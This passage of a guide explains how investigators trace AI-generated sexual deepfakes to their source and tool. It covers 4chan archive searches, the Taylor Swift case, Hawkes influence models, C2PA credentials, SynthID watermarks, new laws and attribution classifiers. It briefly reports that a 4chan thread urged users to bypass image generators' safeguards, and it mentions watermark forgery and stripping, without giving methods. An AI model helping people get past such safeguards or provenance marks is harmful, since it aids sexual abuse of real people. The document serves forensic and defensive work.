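The next step is to search archives of message boards and public chat channels, usually by text. Oehmig (2026), in *High risk, small platforms*, collected 7,616 posts from 4chan with search words such as "nudify" and "deepfake". This kind of search misses pictures posted without any of the search words. Archives also have gaps. Zannettou and colleagues found 13.2 million posts with images on /pol/ but could collect only 4.3 million images, partly because many were duplicates and some were gone.

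The investigator then converts all times to one time zone and puts the copies in order. Each post shows only that the image existed by then. If the earliest copy is on an ordinary social network, the account that posted it may help trace the image further back. In August 2024, Donald Trump and others shared fake images of Taylor Swift and her fans endorsing Trump for president, and DFRLab's *Fake it off* (2024) reports that they came from satirical accounts on X. On 4chan there is rarely an account to follow, because most posts are anonymous (more than 95% of those that Medeiros and colleagues collected). The best evidence there is usually the conversation around the image.

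Requests, failed attempts and questions about technique all suggest that people were making images in the thread. The most convincing sign is when one user uploads an ordinary photograph and another soon replies with an altered version of it. The altered version is unlikely to be a repost unless someone had already altered that photograph. A reply to a simple request for pictures of a celebrity is weaker evidence, because the pictures may come from an old collection.

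Such pairs appeared during the 2026 Winter Olympics. *Abusing Athletes* (López G., 2026), a Graphika report, describes sexual images of five athletes, including the American figure skater Alysa Liu. In some 4chan threads, users submitted photographs of Liu, and others replied with AI-generated sexual images and a video of her. Users also shared or asked for LoRAs that they said would reproduce four of the athletes. This is good evidence that people on the board made images and did not just pass them around, though it does not show that every image of these athletes came from there.

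Open Measures, a company that runs a search tool for fringe platforms, investigated separately and, according to López G., also found that 4chan users had generated and "traded" sexual images of Olympic athletes. The two companies' agreement makes a misreading of the threads less likely. It doesn't rule out an earlier source elsewhere, because both were looking at posts on the same site.

Requests for images are weak evidence that a community produced them. Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests for generated images on /b/ and found that only 62 (0.4%) had received a reply with an image or other material. The true share may be higher, because the software that classified the posts made many mistakes in this category and people who made images could reply without linking to the request. The researchers also classified 111,470 posts as sharing content and only 408 as reposts, but they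 did not see the images and could recognise a repost only if the text indicated it.

### The Taylor Swift images

On Wednesday, January 24, 2024, AI-generated sexual images of Taylor Swift flooded X. One post received more than 45 million views and stayed up for about 17 hours, according to a report by The Verge quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. The next day, the technology site 404 Media reported that the images had come from a Telegram group dedicated to abusive images of women. In early February, Graphika traced them to a 4chan community that held a recurring challenge to make such pictures of famous women. The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study* (2024) gives most of the dates, and 404 Media's report adds the one for January 23:

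- January 6: the first sexually explicit AI image of Swift appeared in the 4chan thread, according to Graphika.
- January 15: a website known for sexualised pictures of celebrities posted the Swift images, according to the Daily Mail.
- January 17: the images were reportedly on Telegram.
- January 18: they emerged on X, six days before they went viral.
- January 23: the "exact same images" that would flood X the next day were in the Telegram group, according to 404 Media.

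The two Telegram dates are compatible if 404 Media's reporters saw a later post or looked at a different group.

Posts in the 4chan thread strongly suggest that people were making images for it. They encouraged users to get around image generators' safeguards and share their tricks. Some users received compliments on their pictures and requests for the prompts, and one complained that a prompt had produced an image of a celebrity in a swimsuit instead of a nude. These posts show that the community produced sexual images of celebrities, but they don't identify the images that went viral.

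It is less clear whether the January 6 image was one of those that later went viral on X or only similar to them. Graphika concluded that the viral images came from this community, which the Times reports as "probably" and CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* as "likely". Neither says that the January 6 image was one of them. The date alone is weak evidence that the viral images came from this community, because its members regularly made sexual images of famous women and targeted many of them more often than Swift. Someone there might well have posted an explicit picture of Swift in early January even if the viral images had come from somewhere else. A match between a viral image and a picture posted in the thread before January 15 would be much better evidence.

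NBC New York reported that the origin of the images was unclear, but that a watermark on them pointed to a years-old website known for fake celebrity nudes. This may be the website in the Daily Mail's report. If so, the viral copies probably passed through it before reaching X, since such sites often stamp their name on pictures that others have made. But the images could also have originated there.

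The claim that the viral images were on Telegram before they spread widely on X has the best support, because 404 Media says its reporters saw the same images in both places. The images likely came from the 4chan community, and 404 Media also named 4chan as a source. The published dates don't establish that the first of the viral images appeared on January 6.

The companies' statements don't establish which tool made the images. According to CBS News, OpenAI said that nobody had made them with ChatGPT or OpenAI's programming interface, which outside developers use to build on its models. The Times reports a broader denial that covers all of OpenAI's tools. The difference matters because Microsoft's image generators, Designer and Bing Image Creator, ran on OpenAI's DALL-E model, so the narrower denial could be true even if someone had made the images with one of them.

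Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied that its tools had produced the images. In early February it said it was still investigating and had strengthened its safety systems. *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reports that the company changed Designer after an earlier 404 Media story. This suggests Microsoft took the reported method seriously, but a company can fix a weakness without knowing whether anyone used it to make a particular image.

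Four later reports repeated earlier attributions without adding new evidence, and three of them stated those attributions as fact. 404 Media had written that "at least one tool the group uses" was a free Microsoft generator. Platformer quotes this sentence but states in the same article that Designer created the images. BNN Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* repeats the sequence from 4chan to Telegram to X and attributes it to Graphika. Two years later, CyberScoop's *From fake nudes to fake quotes* gives the 4chan origin as fact. The title of the OECD's entry, *AI-Generated Deepfake Images of Taylor Swift Originate from 4Chan Challenge* (2024), does the same.

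### Estimating influence with Hawkes processes

With thousands of images, researchers can estimate how strongly one community influences another from the timing of posts. The usual tool is a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Here an event is a post of a certain image or one of its variants. The expected rate of posts in community B at time t is

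λ(t) = μ + Σ wᵢ g(t − tᵢ)

where μ is the background rate, meaning the rate at which posts would appear in B without any influence from the earlier posts in the data. The sum adds up the effects of those earlier posts. Post i happened at time tᵢ, and wᵢ is the weight from its community to B. The function g describes how the effect is spread over time, and it usually fades. *A Quantitative Approach to Understanding Online Antisemitism* (2018), which applies the method to an antisemitic caricature, explains that a weight of 1.5 from A to B means that each post in A causes 1.5 additional posts in B on average.

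Suppose a picture appears on a forum at noon and on a social network at 2 p.m. The expected rate on the network at 2 p.m. is 0.16 posts per hour, of which 0.04 is the background rate and 0.12 comes from the forum post. The probability that the forum post caused the network post is then 0.12 divided by 0.16, or 75%.

A second post appears on the network at 3 p.m. By then the effect of the forum post has faded to 0.08, the first network post also adds 0.08, and the background rate is still 0.04. The forum post and the first network post therefore each have a 40% chance of being the direct cause. The first network post had a 75% chance of coming from the forum, so the forum's total share is 40% plus 75% of 40%, or 70%.

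Zannettou and colleagues used this method on images posted between July 2016 and July 2017 on /pol/, Twitter, Gab, the pro-Trump Reddit forum The_Donald and the rest of Reddit. They found that /pol/ was the largest outside source of memes for The_Donald, Gab and the rest of Reddit, mainly because its users posted so many. But they estimated that every 100 meme posts on /pol/ led to only about 4 posts elsewhere, compared with 46 for every 100 on The_Donald.

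These estimates depend on the model including the communities that spread the content. Suppose that, in the example, a private chat group had shared the picture at 11 a.m. and its members had copied it first to the forum and then to the network. A model without the chat group would still assign a 75% probability to the forum having caused the first network post, although the forum had no influence on it. If this happened regularly, the model would also overestimate the weight from the forum to the network. If the group's members copied content only to the network, the model would include the group's influence in the network's background rate, and the network would appear to be the origin.

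Zannettou and colleagues acknowledge that the background rate includes memes from communities outside the model. But they had only a 1% sample of Twitter, so the first tweet of any meme was probably missing from the data. The model may therefore have credited /pol/ with some memes that began on Twitter. The researchers also built their image groups only from /pol/, Gab and The_Donald, which left out memes that never appeared in any of these.

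A hidden source can sometimes be detected from its effects. *Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an unobserved common cause leaves a recognisable pattern in the correlations between the observed series of events. One condition is that every influence follows the same time course and differs only in strength. This is a strong assumption for online communities, because a busy board may react within minutes and a small website within days.

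For a single incident, a Hawkes estimate is at best background information. A dozen known copies of a picture are too few to fit a model, and weights estimated from political memes in 2017 may not apply to sexual images in 2026. An investigator might use a recent estimate to decide where to search first, but would still need evidence about the image itself.

### Deleted threads, private groups and cross-posting

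Even famous images often cannot be traced to their origin. Zannettou and colleagues also examined Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia whose contributors research the history of memes, and found that it listed the origin of 28% of its memes as unknown.

Deletion explains only some of these failures. Many communities are private from the start, and some users move to private groups. On /b/, Medeiros and colleagues found 1,130 mentions of Telegram and 547 of Session, an encrypted messaging app that requires no identifying information. One user said they reserved "more extreme" images for Session. If such an image later leaks onto 4chan, the 4chan post will probably be its first known appearance, even though it came from a private group.

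This makes it difficult to tell which way content moves. Oehmig calls 4chan an "origin point" from which content moves to more private platforms, and counts 318 posts that mention the messaging app Kik, 271 that mention Discord, 114 Teleguard and 32 Telegram. These mentions show that 4chan users pointed one another to private services, but not where the images first appeared. Someone who brings a picture from a private group to 4chan need not mention the group. Researchers can also search 4chan far more easily than private chats, so they probably attribute some images to 4chan that first appeared elsewhere.

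Cross-posting weakens the evidence from timing. Someone who makes an image and belongs to both a board and a chat group may upload it to both within a minute, and the order then depends on which upload finished first. Saying that the image spread from the board to the group would be wrong, because one person posted it in both places. A gap of several days is more informative, although the same person may still have posted both copies.

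Communities also move between sites, so an investigator who relies on last year's list of likely sources may search the wrong place. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) reports that after a deepfake site closed while new regulation was coming in, new posts and requests increased on other sites, including 4chan, and some of these sites gained new contributors. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that 4chan's Adult Requests board closed in May 2026 and some of its discussion continued on the Technology board.

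For most victims, there may be few copies to trace. Cui and colleagues estimate that 56% of the AI-generated sexual images and videos they found on Adult Requests showed people who were not public figures. Such images rarely spread widely, so there may be only one public copy and no others to arrange by date. The source photograph is then often the best lead, especially if only a few people had access to it.

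### Blaming a whole community

Saying that "4chan made these images" blames a very large number of people, most of whom had nothing to do with them. The site receives about 37 million visits a month, according to Oehmig. Even on a board devoted to requests for such images, a few people produce much of the content. In a study covering only 41 days, Cui and colleagues found that the most prolific producer on the Adult Requests board had made 780 of the 24,105 images and videos they identified.

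Open Measures found more than 36,000 posts about AI image-making on the Technology board between May 20 and September 8, 2026, with purposes ranging from benign to malicious. Some users said they wanted to make sexual images of real people, while others discussed ordinary uses of the same software. Treating every participant as a suspect would accuse many people who had done nothing wrong. It is fairer and more accurate to name only the thread or group of posts that the evidence covers.

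Publicity can also help the abusers. Medeiros and colleagues cite earlier findings that activity on technical forums rose sharply after news coverage of DeepNude, an early app for undressing women in photographs. Discussing the Swift images, Graphika's analyst said the 4chan community saw new restrictions as "just another obstacle to 'defeat'", so a public accusation might serve as a reward. A published report can describe and date a thread without linking to it, and the exact address can go to the police or the platform. Medeiros and colleagues similarly paraphrase users' comments and don't name the Reddit forums they studied.

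An investigator can criticise the company that runs 4chan for the site's rules and moderation without claiming that its users as a group made a particular image. The Times noted in 2024 that 4chan's sitewide rules did not specifically prohibit explicit AI-generated images of real adults, and Ofcom has since investigated whether the site meets its duties on illegal content.

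## Identifying the tool from metadata, credentials and watermarks

Early copies are also usually the best ones to examine when identifying the tool, because people remove some provenance marks, often without meaning to, when they upload, screenshot or edit an image. Investigators tend to start with visible labels and ordinary metadata, which are the easiest marks to read, and then look for signed credentials and invisible watermarks.

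### Visible labels

A visible label can be a generator's logo in the corner of a picture or a platform's notice next to a post. Anyone with a basic image editor can crop a logo out or paste one in, so a logo is only a lead that needs confirmation. Logos may also become less common. In August 2026 Google began letting users remove its visible mark, though the invisible SynthID watermark stays, as Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*.

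A platform's notice usually reveals even less about the tool. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to several platforms in 2025, only YouTube displayed a notice. According to the AI Incident Database's copy of the Post's article, the notice read "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI and appeared only when users opened the video's description.

### Ordinary metadata

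Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture, such as the date or the name of the software. Generators can use one standard field, Digital Source Type, to mark their output as AI-made. Meta AI writes this field into its images, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry body that defined it. Any program that displays metadata can read the field, but it gives only the type of source, not the product. Other fields may name the software, and some programs also save the prompt and settings.

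Free software can rewrite any unprotected metadata field without leaving a trace, so such metadata is good evidence only if nobody had a reason to change it. Platforms may also ignore it. Instagram recognised some of Meta AI's images as AI-generated in March 2026, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, apparently because they never examined the relevant field. An investigator should therefore inspect the file rather than rely on a platform's label.

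### Signed credentials

Signed credentials solve the problem of undetected changes. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its marks are called Content Credentials, and the record inside the file is a manifest. A generator writes one as follows:

1. It lists its assertions, for example that a certain AI product created the image at a certain time.
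2. It calculates a cryptographic hash of the image and adds it to the manifest, which ties the record to this one image.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the company holds.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside body called a certificate authority confirms that the matching public key belongs to the company.

Anyone can check the result with free software, without the company's help. The software recalculates the hash, uses the public key to test the signature and examines the certificate. A higher authority may have signed the certificate authority's own certificate, so the software follows the chain upwards until it reaches one on its trusted list. The hash no longer matches if somebody has altered the picture, and the signature fails if they have altered the manifest. A forger could write and sign a new manifest, but would need a trusted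 certificate in the company's name to pass it off as the company's.

A valid credential is the best public evidence of which company's tool produced a file, and it often names the product but rarely identifies the user. It proves only that the company made the assertions and that nobody has changed them since. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene is true. For example, a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene.

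The hash skips some parts of the file, called the exclusion range, partly because the manifest sits inside the file and cannot contain its own hash. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, objects that somebody can change the bits in this range without the software detecting it. It argues that a provenance system should protect every bit, including other metadata. Until the standard does this, an investigator who finds a valid credential and an ordinary date field in the same file shouldn't assume that the signature covers the date.

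The larger weakness is that credentials are easy to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file strip them. C2PA therefore allows a company to store the manifest elsewhere and link the picture to it with an invisible watermark.

### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive a screenshot. Google's SynthID uses two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025, *SynthID-Image*). The encoder works on finished images, so it can mark the output of any model. It makes small changes to the pixels, which the decoder is trained to recognise.

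Detecting a watermark is a statistical test. In a simplified system, a generator hides the same secret sequence of 64 ones and zeros in all its images, and a detector reads 64 values from each image it checks. In an unmarked image, each value has a 50% chance of matching the secret one, so about 32 will match. If the detector reports a watermark whenever it finds at least 45 matches, its false-positive rate is about 0.08%, because that is how often an unmarked image reaches 45 by chance. An undamaged marked image gives 64 matches, so compression or cropping can change up to 19 values before the detector misses the watermark. A higher threshold would reduce false positives but miss more damaged images.

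Engineers cannot calculate a neural network detector's false-positive rate this way, so they have to measure it by running the detector on many unmarked images. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners detected 99.72% of marked images in tests with worst-case alterations, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. These figures come from Google and may not apply to its public checker.

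Even with such a good detector, the reliability of a positive result depends on how many of the images checked carry the watermark. Suppose a platform screens 10,000 images, of which 100 are watermarked. The detector finds nearly all of the 100 but also flags about 10 of the 9,900 unmarked images, so about 9% of its positive results are wrong. If a fact-checker instead submits 10,000 suspicious images and half are watermarked, the detector gives nearly 5,000 correct positive results and about 5 false ones, an error rate of 0.1%. A positive result on a picture that already looks artificial is therefore much stronger evidence than one from a mass screening.

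Google opened its watermark checker to everyone in early October 2026. It recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Apple is to follow "soon" (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). For an image, the checker reports only whether it found a watermark, so a positive result narrows the tool down to these companies' products. OpenAI's own checker can narrow it further because it covers only OpenAI's output.

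Google asks users to submit the highest-quality copy they have. It deletes the upload after giving the result but keeps a fingerprint of the file for 24 hours. Submitting a sexual image of a real person to a public checker sends it to another company, so the caution about saving such images also applies.

A watermark can also contain a message, which Gowal and colleagues call the payload. They write that it can be adapted to different models and users, so in principle a company could read much more from a picture than the public can. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes embedding information that identifies the user, so investigators could trace misuse. The watermark would then be evidence about the account as well as the tool, but it would also make every harmless picture traceable to its maker.

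### Forged and transplanted marks

Someone might forge a mark to make a genuine photograph look AI-generated, to make a fake look like a photograph or to blame another company's tool. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) classes exploiting people's trust in provenance marks as a "sociotechnical" attack. A forged watermark can damage a company's reputation even if none of its products made the image.

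Signed credentials resist forgery fairly well, because a manifest copied to another picture fails the hash check. A watermark detector has no such signature to verify and tests only whether a signal is present. Gowal and colleagues treat forgery as a serious threat. They call perfect security impossible and aim to make the most important attacks as difficult and expensive as possible.

An investigator can reduce the risk by comparing marks with each other and with the rest of the evidence. If a file has a credential from a camera and a watermark from an image generator, one of them may be false, or the photographer may have edited a real photograph with AI. The disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove forgery. In the McConnell case, the warped machines and disconnected tubes support the watermark result, so a forged watermark is unlikely.

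### What a missing mark means

In The Washington Post's test, no platform kept the Content Credentials on the video or let users see them. In a larger audit in autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55%.

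Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The shares that each platform labelled were:

- LinkedIn and Pinterest: 67% each
- YouTube: about 50%
- TikTok: about a third
- Instagram: 14% (15 of 105 images)

All the platforms except Instagram had improved. Some failures began with the generators, since Meta apparently attached no Content Credentials to the output of its own AI site. The results are probably worse for misused images, because many of the people who make them use tools that add no marks or try to remove the marks.

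These audits measured what platforms displayed, which can differ from what they detected. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind the C2PA standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally. A platform may therefore have evidence that an unlabelled post contains an AI-generated image. Police who can demand the original upload may find a credential that is missing from the public copy.

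The fewer marks survive, the weaker a missing mark is as evidence that an image is real. Suppose half of the images a helpline receives are AI-generated and only one in ten of these still has a mark. Out of 100 images, 45 are then AI-generated without a mark and 50 are real, so finding no mark lowers the probability that an image is AI-generated only from 50% to 47%. The probability would hardly change at all in cases that mostly involve downloadable models, which often leave no mark.

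A missing mark can be more informative about one particular tool. Google puts SynthID on all its AI-generated imagery, so a claim that Gemini made a recent image is probably wrong if a high-quality copy has no watermark. This inference is much weaker for a poor copy. EBU's (2026) review of detection tools reports that Google's detector missed the watermark in a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated image. Internet users also offer programs that they say remove SynthID. A missing watermark can't rule out OpenAI's tools if the image was made before the company adopted SynthID.

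### Which tools leave marks

The following table combines findings by EBU, IPTC and Indicator:

| Company | Signed credentials | Invisible watermark | Public checker covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | SynthID | Images, video, audio |
| OpenAI | Yes | SynthID | Images, audio |
| Meta | None found in March 2026 | Content Seal | Images, video, audio |
| ByteDance (TikTok, CapCut) | Yes | Yes | Images, video |

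The checkers vary in quality. EBU cites a July 2026 Reuters analysis in which Meta's checker failed to recognise some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the checker was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. In August, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for checkers from 13 AI tool providers and found that seven apparently had no dedicated public one. Only one of the other providers' checkers recognised every image from its own company's tool.

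An investigator without a suspected tool may therefore need to try several checkers, and still cannot test for some popular tools. Negative results from every available checker leave many possibilities open.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the duty has applied since August 2, 2026 to systems that entered the market on or after that date, and since December 2 to older ones. The mark must show that AI generated or manipulated the content, but it doesn't have to name the tool, so a provider could comply with a mark that is of little use for attribution.

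A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Providers that follow it use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark because, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains, no single technique is good enough. The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) considers it the only technology that meets the requirements for signed metadata. In practice, the code should therefore lead to marks that identify at least the company that signed them.

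By November 18, 2026, 103 organisations had signed the providers' section of the code, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which publishes downloadable image models. Midjourney, a popular image generator, and xAI are not on the list. Companies that haven't signed are still bound by the legal duty, and they have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

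California's rules are much more useful for identifying a tool. The state's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, and the legislature rewrote it in September with a bill called SB 1000. Under the new text, published by CalMatters (2026), a provider must, where technically feasible, put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that contains or links to the following information:

- the provider's name
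- the name and version of the AI system
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it

The last item would show whether AI made a whole picture or only changed an existing one, which a plain watermark cannot do. The unique identifier could be even more valuable, because police could use it to find the user if the provider keeps a record of which account received which identifier. The public cannot do this, because the free checking tool that each provider must offer is not allowed to reveal personal information without that person's consent.

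Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that SB 1000 also removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the act now covers small providers, and dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, as TechInformed reported when the act took effect.

The act may be less effective when one company licenses its model to another, as xAI allegedly did for the app in the Tennessee case. A provider has to tell its licensees about their obligations and act if it knows that one of them has modified the system so that it no longer complies, but it doesn't have to monitor them. Even a correct disclosure might name the company behind the model but not the app the customer used.

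From January 1, 2027, California will also regulate large platforms, including social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. The law, AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026), requires them to detect provenance data, show users whether it identifies content as AI-generated and let them inspect it. Platforms must not knowingly strip the data if they can technically avoid doing so. If they offer the data for download, the format must make it hard to attach to unrelated content, which should make transplanted marks less common. The duties cover only marks compatible with widely adopted standards, and a screenshot will still lack the signed credential.

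## Identifying the tool from statistical traces in the content

Many images reach investigators without a provenance mark, because the generator never added one or because someone took a screenshot, which removed it. The picture itself may still contain evidence of the tool. Generators unintentionally leave small regularities in their output, for example in overall brightness or in how neighbouring pixels relate, and a classifier can learn which regularities go with which model. Researchers call these regularities statistical fingerprints. The name overstates their reliability, because two models can have very similar fingerprints and compressing a file can blur them.

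### Why models leave traces

Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers mix pictures with increasing amounts of random noise and teach a neural network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. Giusti, Guarnera and Battiato (2026), in *Proto-LeakNet*, explain how a mismatch between training and use leaves a trace. At the noisiest stage of training, the network receives

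x_T = √ᾱ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

where x₀ is the original picture, ε is the noise and ᾱ is a number that depends on the developers' settings. In Stable Diffusion, a popular family of downloadable models, √ᾱ is about 0.07. A faint copy of the picture, at 7% of its original strength, therefore remains in the noise. This remnant is the "signal leak".

At any single point, the noise is about 14 times as strong as the leak, but averaging over the whole picture cancels most of the noise and keeps the leaked brightness. In a grid of 64 by 64 points, all with the value 1, the noise typically changes the average by only about 0.016, whereas the leak adds 0.07. The network can therefore learn to infer a picture's overall brightness from the noisy version. When it later starts from pure noise, whose average is close to zero, it tends to produce a picture of medium brightness. The size of this shift towards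 medium brightness depends on the settings and the training pictures, so it can differ between models.

The leak cannot be the only trace, because it disappears if the developers' settings make the last training stage pure noise, and some traces are in the fine detail. For example, many networks enlarge a small internal picture to full size, which leaves patterns among neighbouring pixels. Giusti and colleagues built a classifier around the leak that recognised ten generators in 82.6% of cases. An earlier method that examines small, high-contrast patches of the image reached 83.3%.

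### How a classifier learns them

Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026), in *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, used one of the simplest designs to recognise images from DALL·E 3, an OpenAI model:

1. A general-purpose vision network called CLIP converts each image into a list of 768 numbers.
2. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that DALL·E 3 did or did not make the image.
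3. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. Here these were 200 images from DALL·E 3 and 67 from each of three other generators.

Researchers don't specify which features the classifier should use, so it may learn something other than the fingerprint. Thieu and colleagues took their DALL·E 3 images from one public collection and their other images from different collections, so some of the classifier's success may come from differences in subject matter or file compression. WILD, a dataset of AI-generated faces, reduces this risk by using the same 1,000 prompts for each of its ten main generators.

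A classifier can be good at detection (deciding whether AI made an image) but poor at source attribution (deciding which model made it). *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained for both tasks and tested on generators it had not encountered in training. It separated real from generated images with 95.6% accuracy, but chose the right generator out of five only 75% of the time. A vendor's detection accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its product can correctly identify the tool.

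Most attribution classifiers are also closed-set, meaning that they always choose one of the generators in their training data, so their answer is wrong if a different generator made the image. Developers release new models all the time, so investigators normally need open-set attribution, in which the classifier has to handle images from models it wasn't trained on.

Even closed-set results vary widely. Giusti and colleagues reached 82.6% on the ten WILD generators, while Infantino, Schiavella and Amerini (2026), in *Face-trace*, reached 96.7% on the same generators with the same number of training images. *Face-trace* used a large vision network that others had already trained on ordinary pictures, which may explain the difference.

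### Rejecting and grouping images from unknown generators

Infantino and colleagues then added a way for the system to conclude that an image came from none of the known generators. They trained it on the ten main generators in WILD, which include Midjourney, DALL·E 3 and two versions of a model called Flux, and kept ten others for testing. It works as follows:

1. The vision network converts a face into a list of numbers, from which a small classifier calculates a score for each known generator.
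2. The software combines the scores l₁ to l₁₀ into a single value called the energy, E = −log(exp(l₁) + … + exp(l₁₀)).
3. If the energy is above a threshold, the software rejects the image as the work of an unknown generator. Otherwise it names the generator with the highest score.
4. It adds measurements of fine detail to the description of each rejected image and groups similar images into clusters. Ideally, each cluster contains the output of one unknown generator.

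The energy is low if at least one score is high. With three generators, for instance, scores of 8, 7 and 6 give an energy of −8.4. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a higher energy of −2.4, which suggests that the image fits none of the three generators well. The probabilities that classifiers normally report depend only on the differences between scores, so both sets of scores give the same probabilities: 67%, 24% and 9%.

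The researchers set the threshold so that the software would wrongly reject about 5% of images from known generators. At this setting, it rejected only 48% of images from unseen generators and attributed the other 52% to generators that had not made them. Rejection based on ordinary probabilities caught 44%, so using the energy helped only a little. A stricter threshold would catch more images from unseen generators but would also reject more from known ones.

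The software's ten clusters were better, and 88% of the images it placed came from the most common generator in their cluster. Its main errors were splitting images from one old OpenAI model into two clusters and combining images from Nvidia's and Tencent's models in one.

A cluster can suggest that images from separate incidents came from the same unknown tool, but it doesn't reveal the tool's name. In a version of the system that handles images as they arrive, a cluster needed at least 300 images to count as a new generator. A platform or helpline might collect that many, but a journalist with one picture can't form a new cluster.

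### Learning a new generator from ten examples

An investigator who suspects particular tools can often generate a few sample images with each. Wu and colleagues developed the OmniDFA system for this situation. They collected 1.17 million images from 45 generators and divided the generators into three groups of 15. In each round, they trained the system on two groups and tested it on the third.

OmniDFA examines a shrunken copy of the whole image together with a full-resolution crop, because shrinking an image destroys fine detail. It converts the two into one list of numbers, and training makes these lists similar for images from the same generator and different for images from different generators. To identify which generator made a new image, the software compares the image's list with the lists for a few examples from each candidate generator. A common method is to average the lists for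 each candidate and choose the candidate with the nearest average. The system needs no retraining when a new generator comes out.

With ten examples per generator, OmniDFA identified the correct one 75% of the time when choosing among five unseen generators and 54% of the time when choosing among 15. Random guessing would be right 20% and 7% of the time. Accuracy rose quickly between one example and ten and more slowly after that, so an investigator gains less from generating hundreds of samples than from narrowing down the list of candidate generators.

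These tests always included the right generator among the candidates. If the real tool is missing from an investigator's list, choosing the closest candidate gives a wrong answer that looks certain.

Wu and colleagues also left out LoRAs and other modified versions of a model, to concentrate on models with clearly different designs. The results therefore don't show whether the system could distinguish a base model from the customised versions that people share on forums. This may be possible in principle, since Giusti and colleagues cite an experiment in which a classifier distinguished 50 slightly different versions of one face generator with over 96% accuracy. But the experimenters had all 50 versions, and an investigator rarely has a LoRA that somebody trained in private.

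### Training on unlabelled images

A company that wants to recognise images made by its own model has plenty of examples of them but cannot collect labelled images from every competitor. Thieu and colleagues tried to fill this gap with unlabelled images of the kind found on the web. They first trained their DALL·E 3 classifier on the labelled examples, then trained it further on the unlabelled images, treating all of them as not made by DALL·E 3, although some were.

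On its own, this second step would teach the classifier never to name DALL·E 3. To prevent this, the researchers required the classifier's average error on the labelled examples, measured by the usual training formula, to stay at or below about twice its original level.

They measured the effect with average precision, which shows how consistently a classifier ranks DALL·E 3 images above others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5 in this test. For the three generators hardest to distinguish from DALL·E 3 (Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion XL), the score rose from 0.903 to 0.928.

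This gain is modest, and the test conditions were favourable. The "web" set was a simulation made up of 67 images from each of 14 known sources, including all three hard competitors. The improvement therefore doesn't show how the classifier would handle a model released after the classifier's developers collected the images.

### Compression, resizing and deliberate changes

Most of the results so far are for unaltered files, but a picture from social media has usually been resized and compressed. WILD includes altered copies of its images, made with one, two or three random changes such as compression, cropping, rotation, blur or conversion to greyscale. The table shows how two of the methods performed on these copies.

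| Changes to the image | Naming a known generator: accuracy (Giusti and colleagues) | Grouping images from unknown generators: share from the cluster's most common generator (Infantino and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 89% |
| One | 75.9% | 47% |
| Two | 74.5% | 42% |
| Three | 69.5% | 29% |

Methods for identifying a known generator still work fairly well after images undergo ordinary handling. Grouping images from unknown generators largely fails after a single change to the images, probably because it relies on fine detail, which compression and blur destroy first. Investigators should therefore be wary of linking incidents by clustering images from social media. OmniDFA handled compression well, even when the compression was stronger than in training, but its accuracy dropped noticeably when images were blurred more than in training.

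These changes were random, but someone who wants to hide the tool can choose changes deliberately, for example by altering a picture until a public classifier's output changes. Thieu and colleagues left this problem for future work. Published accuracy figures such as theirs therefore apply to people who don't try to hide the tool or don't know how.

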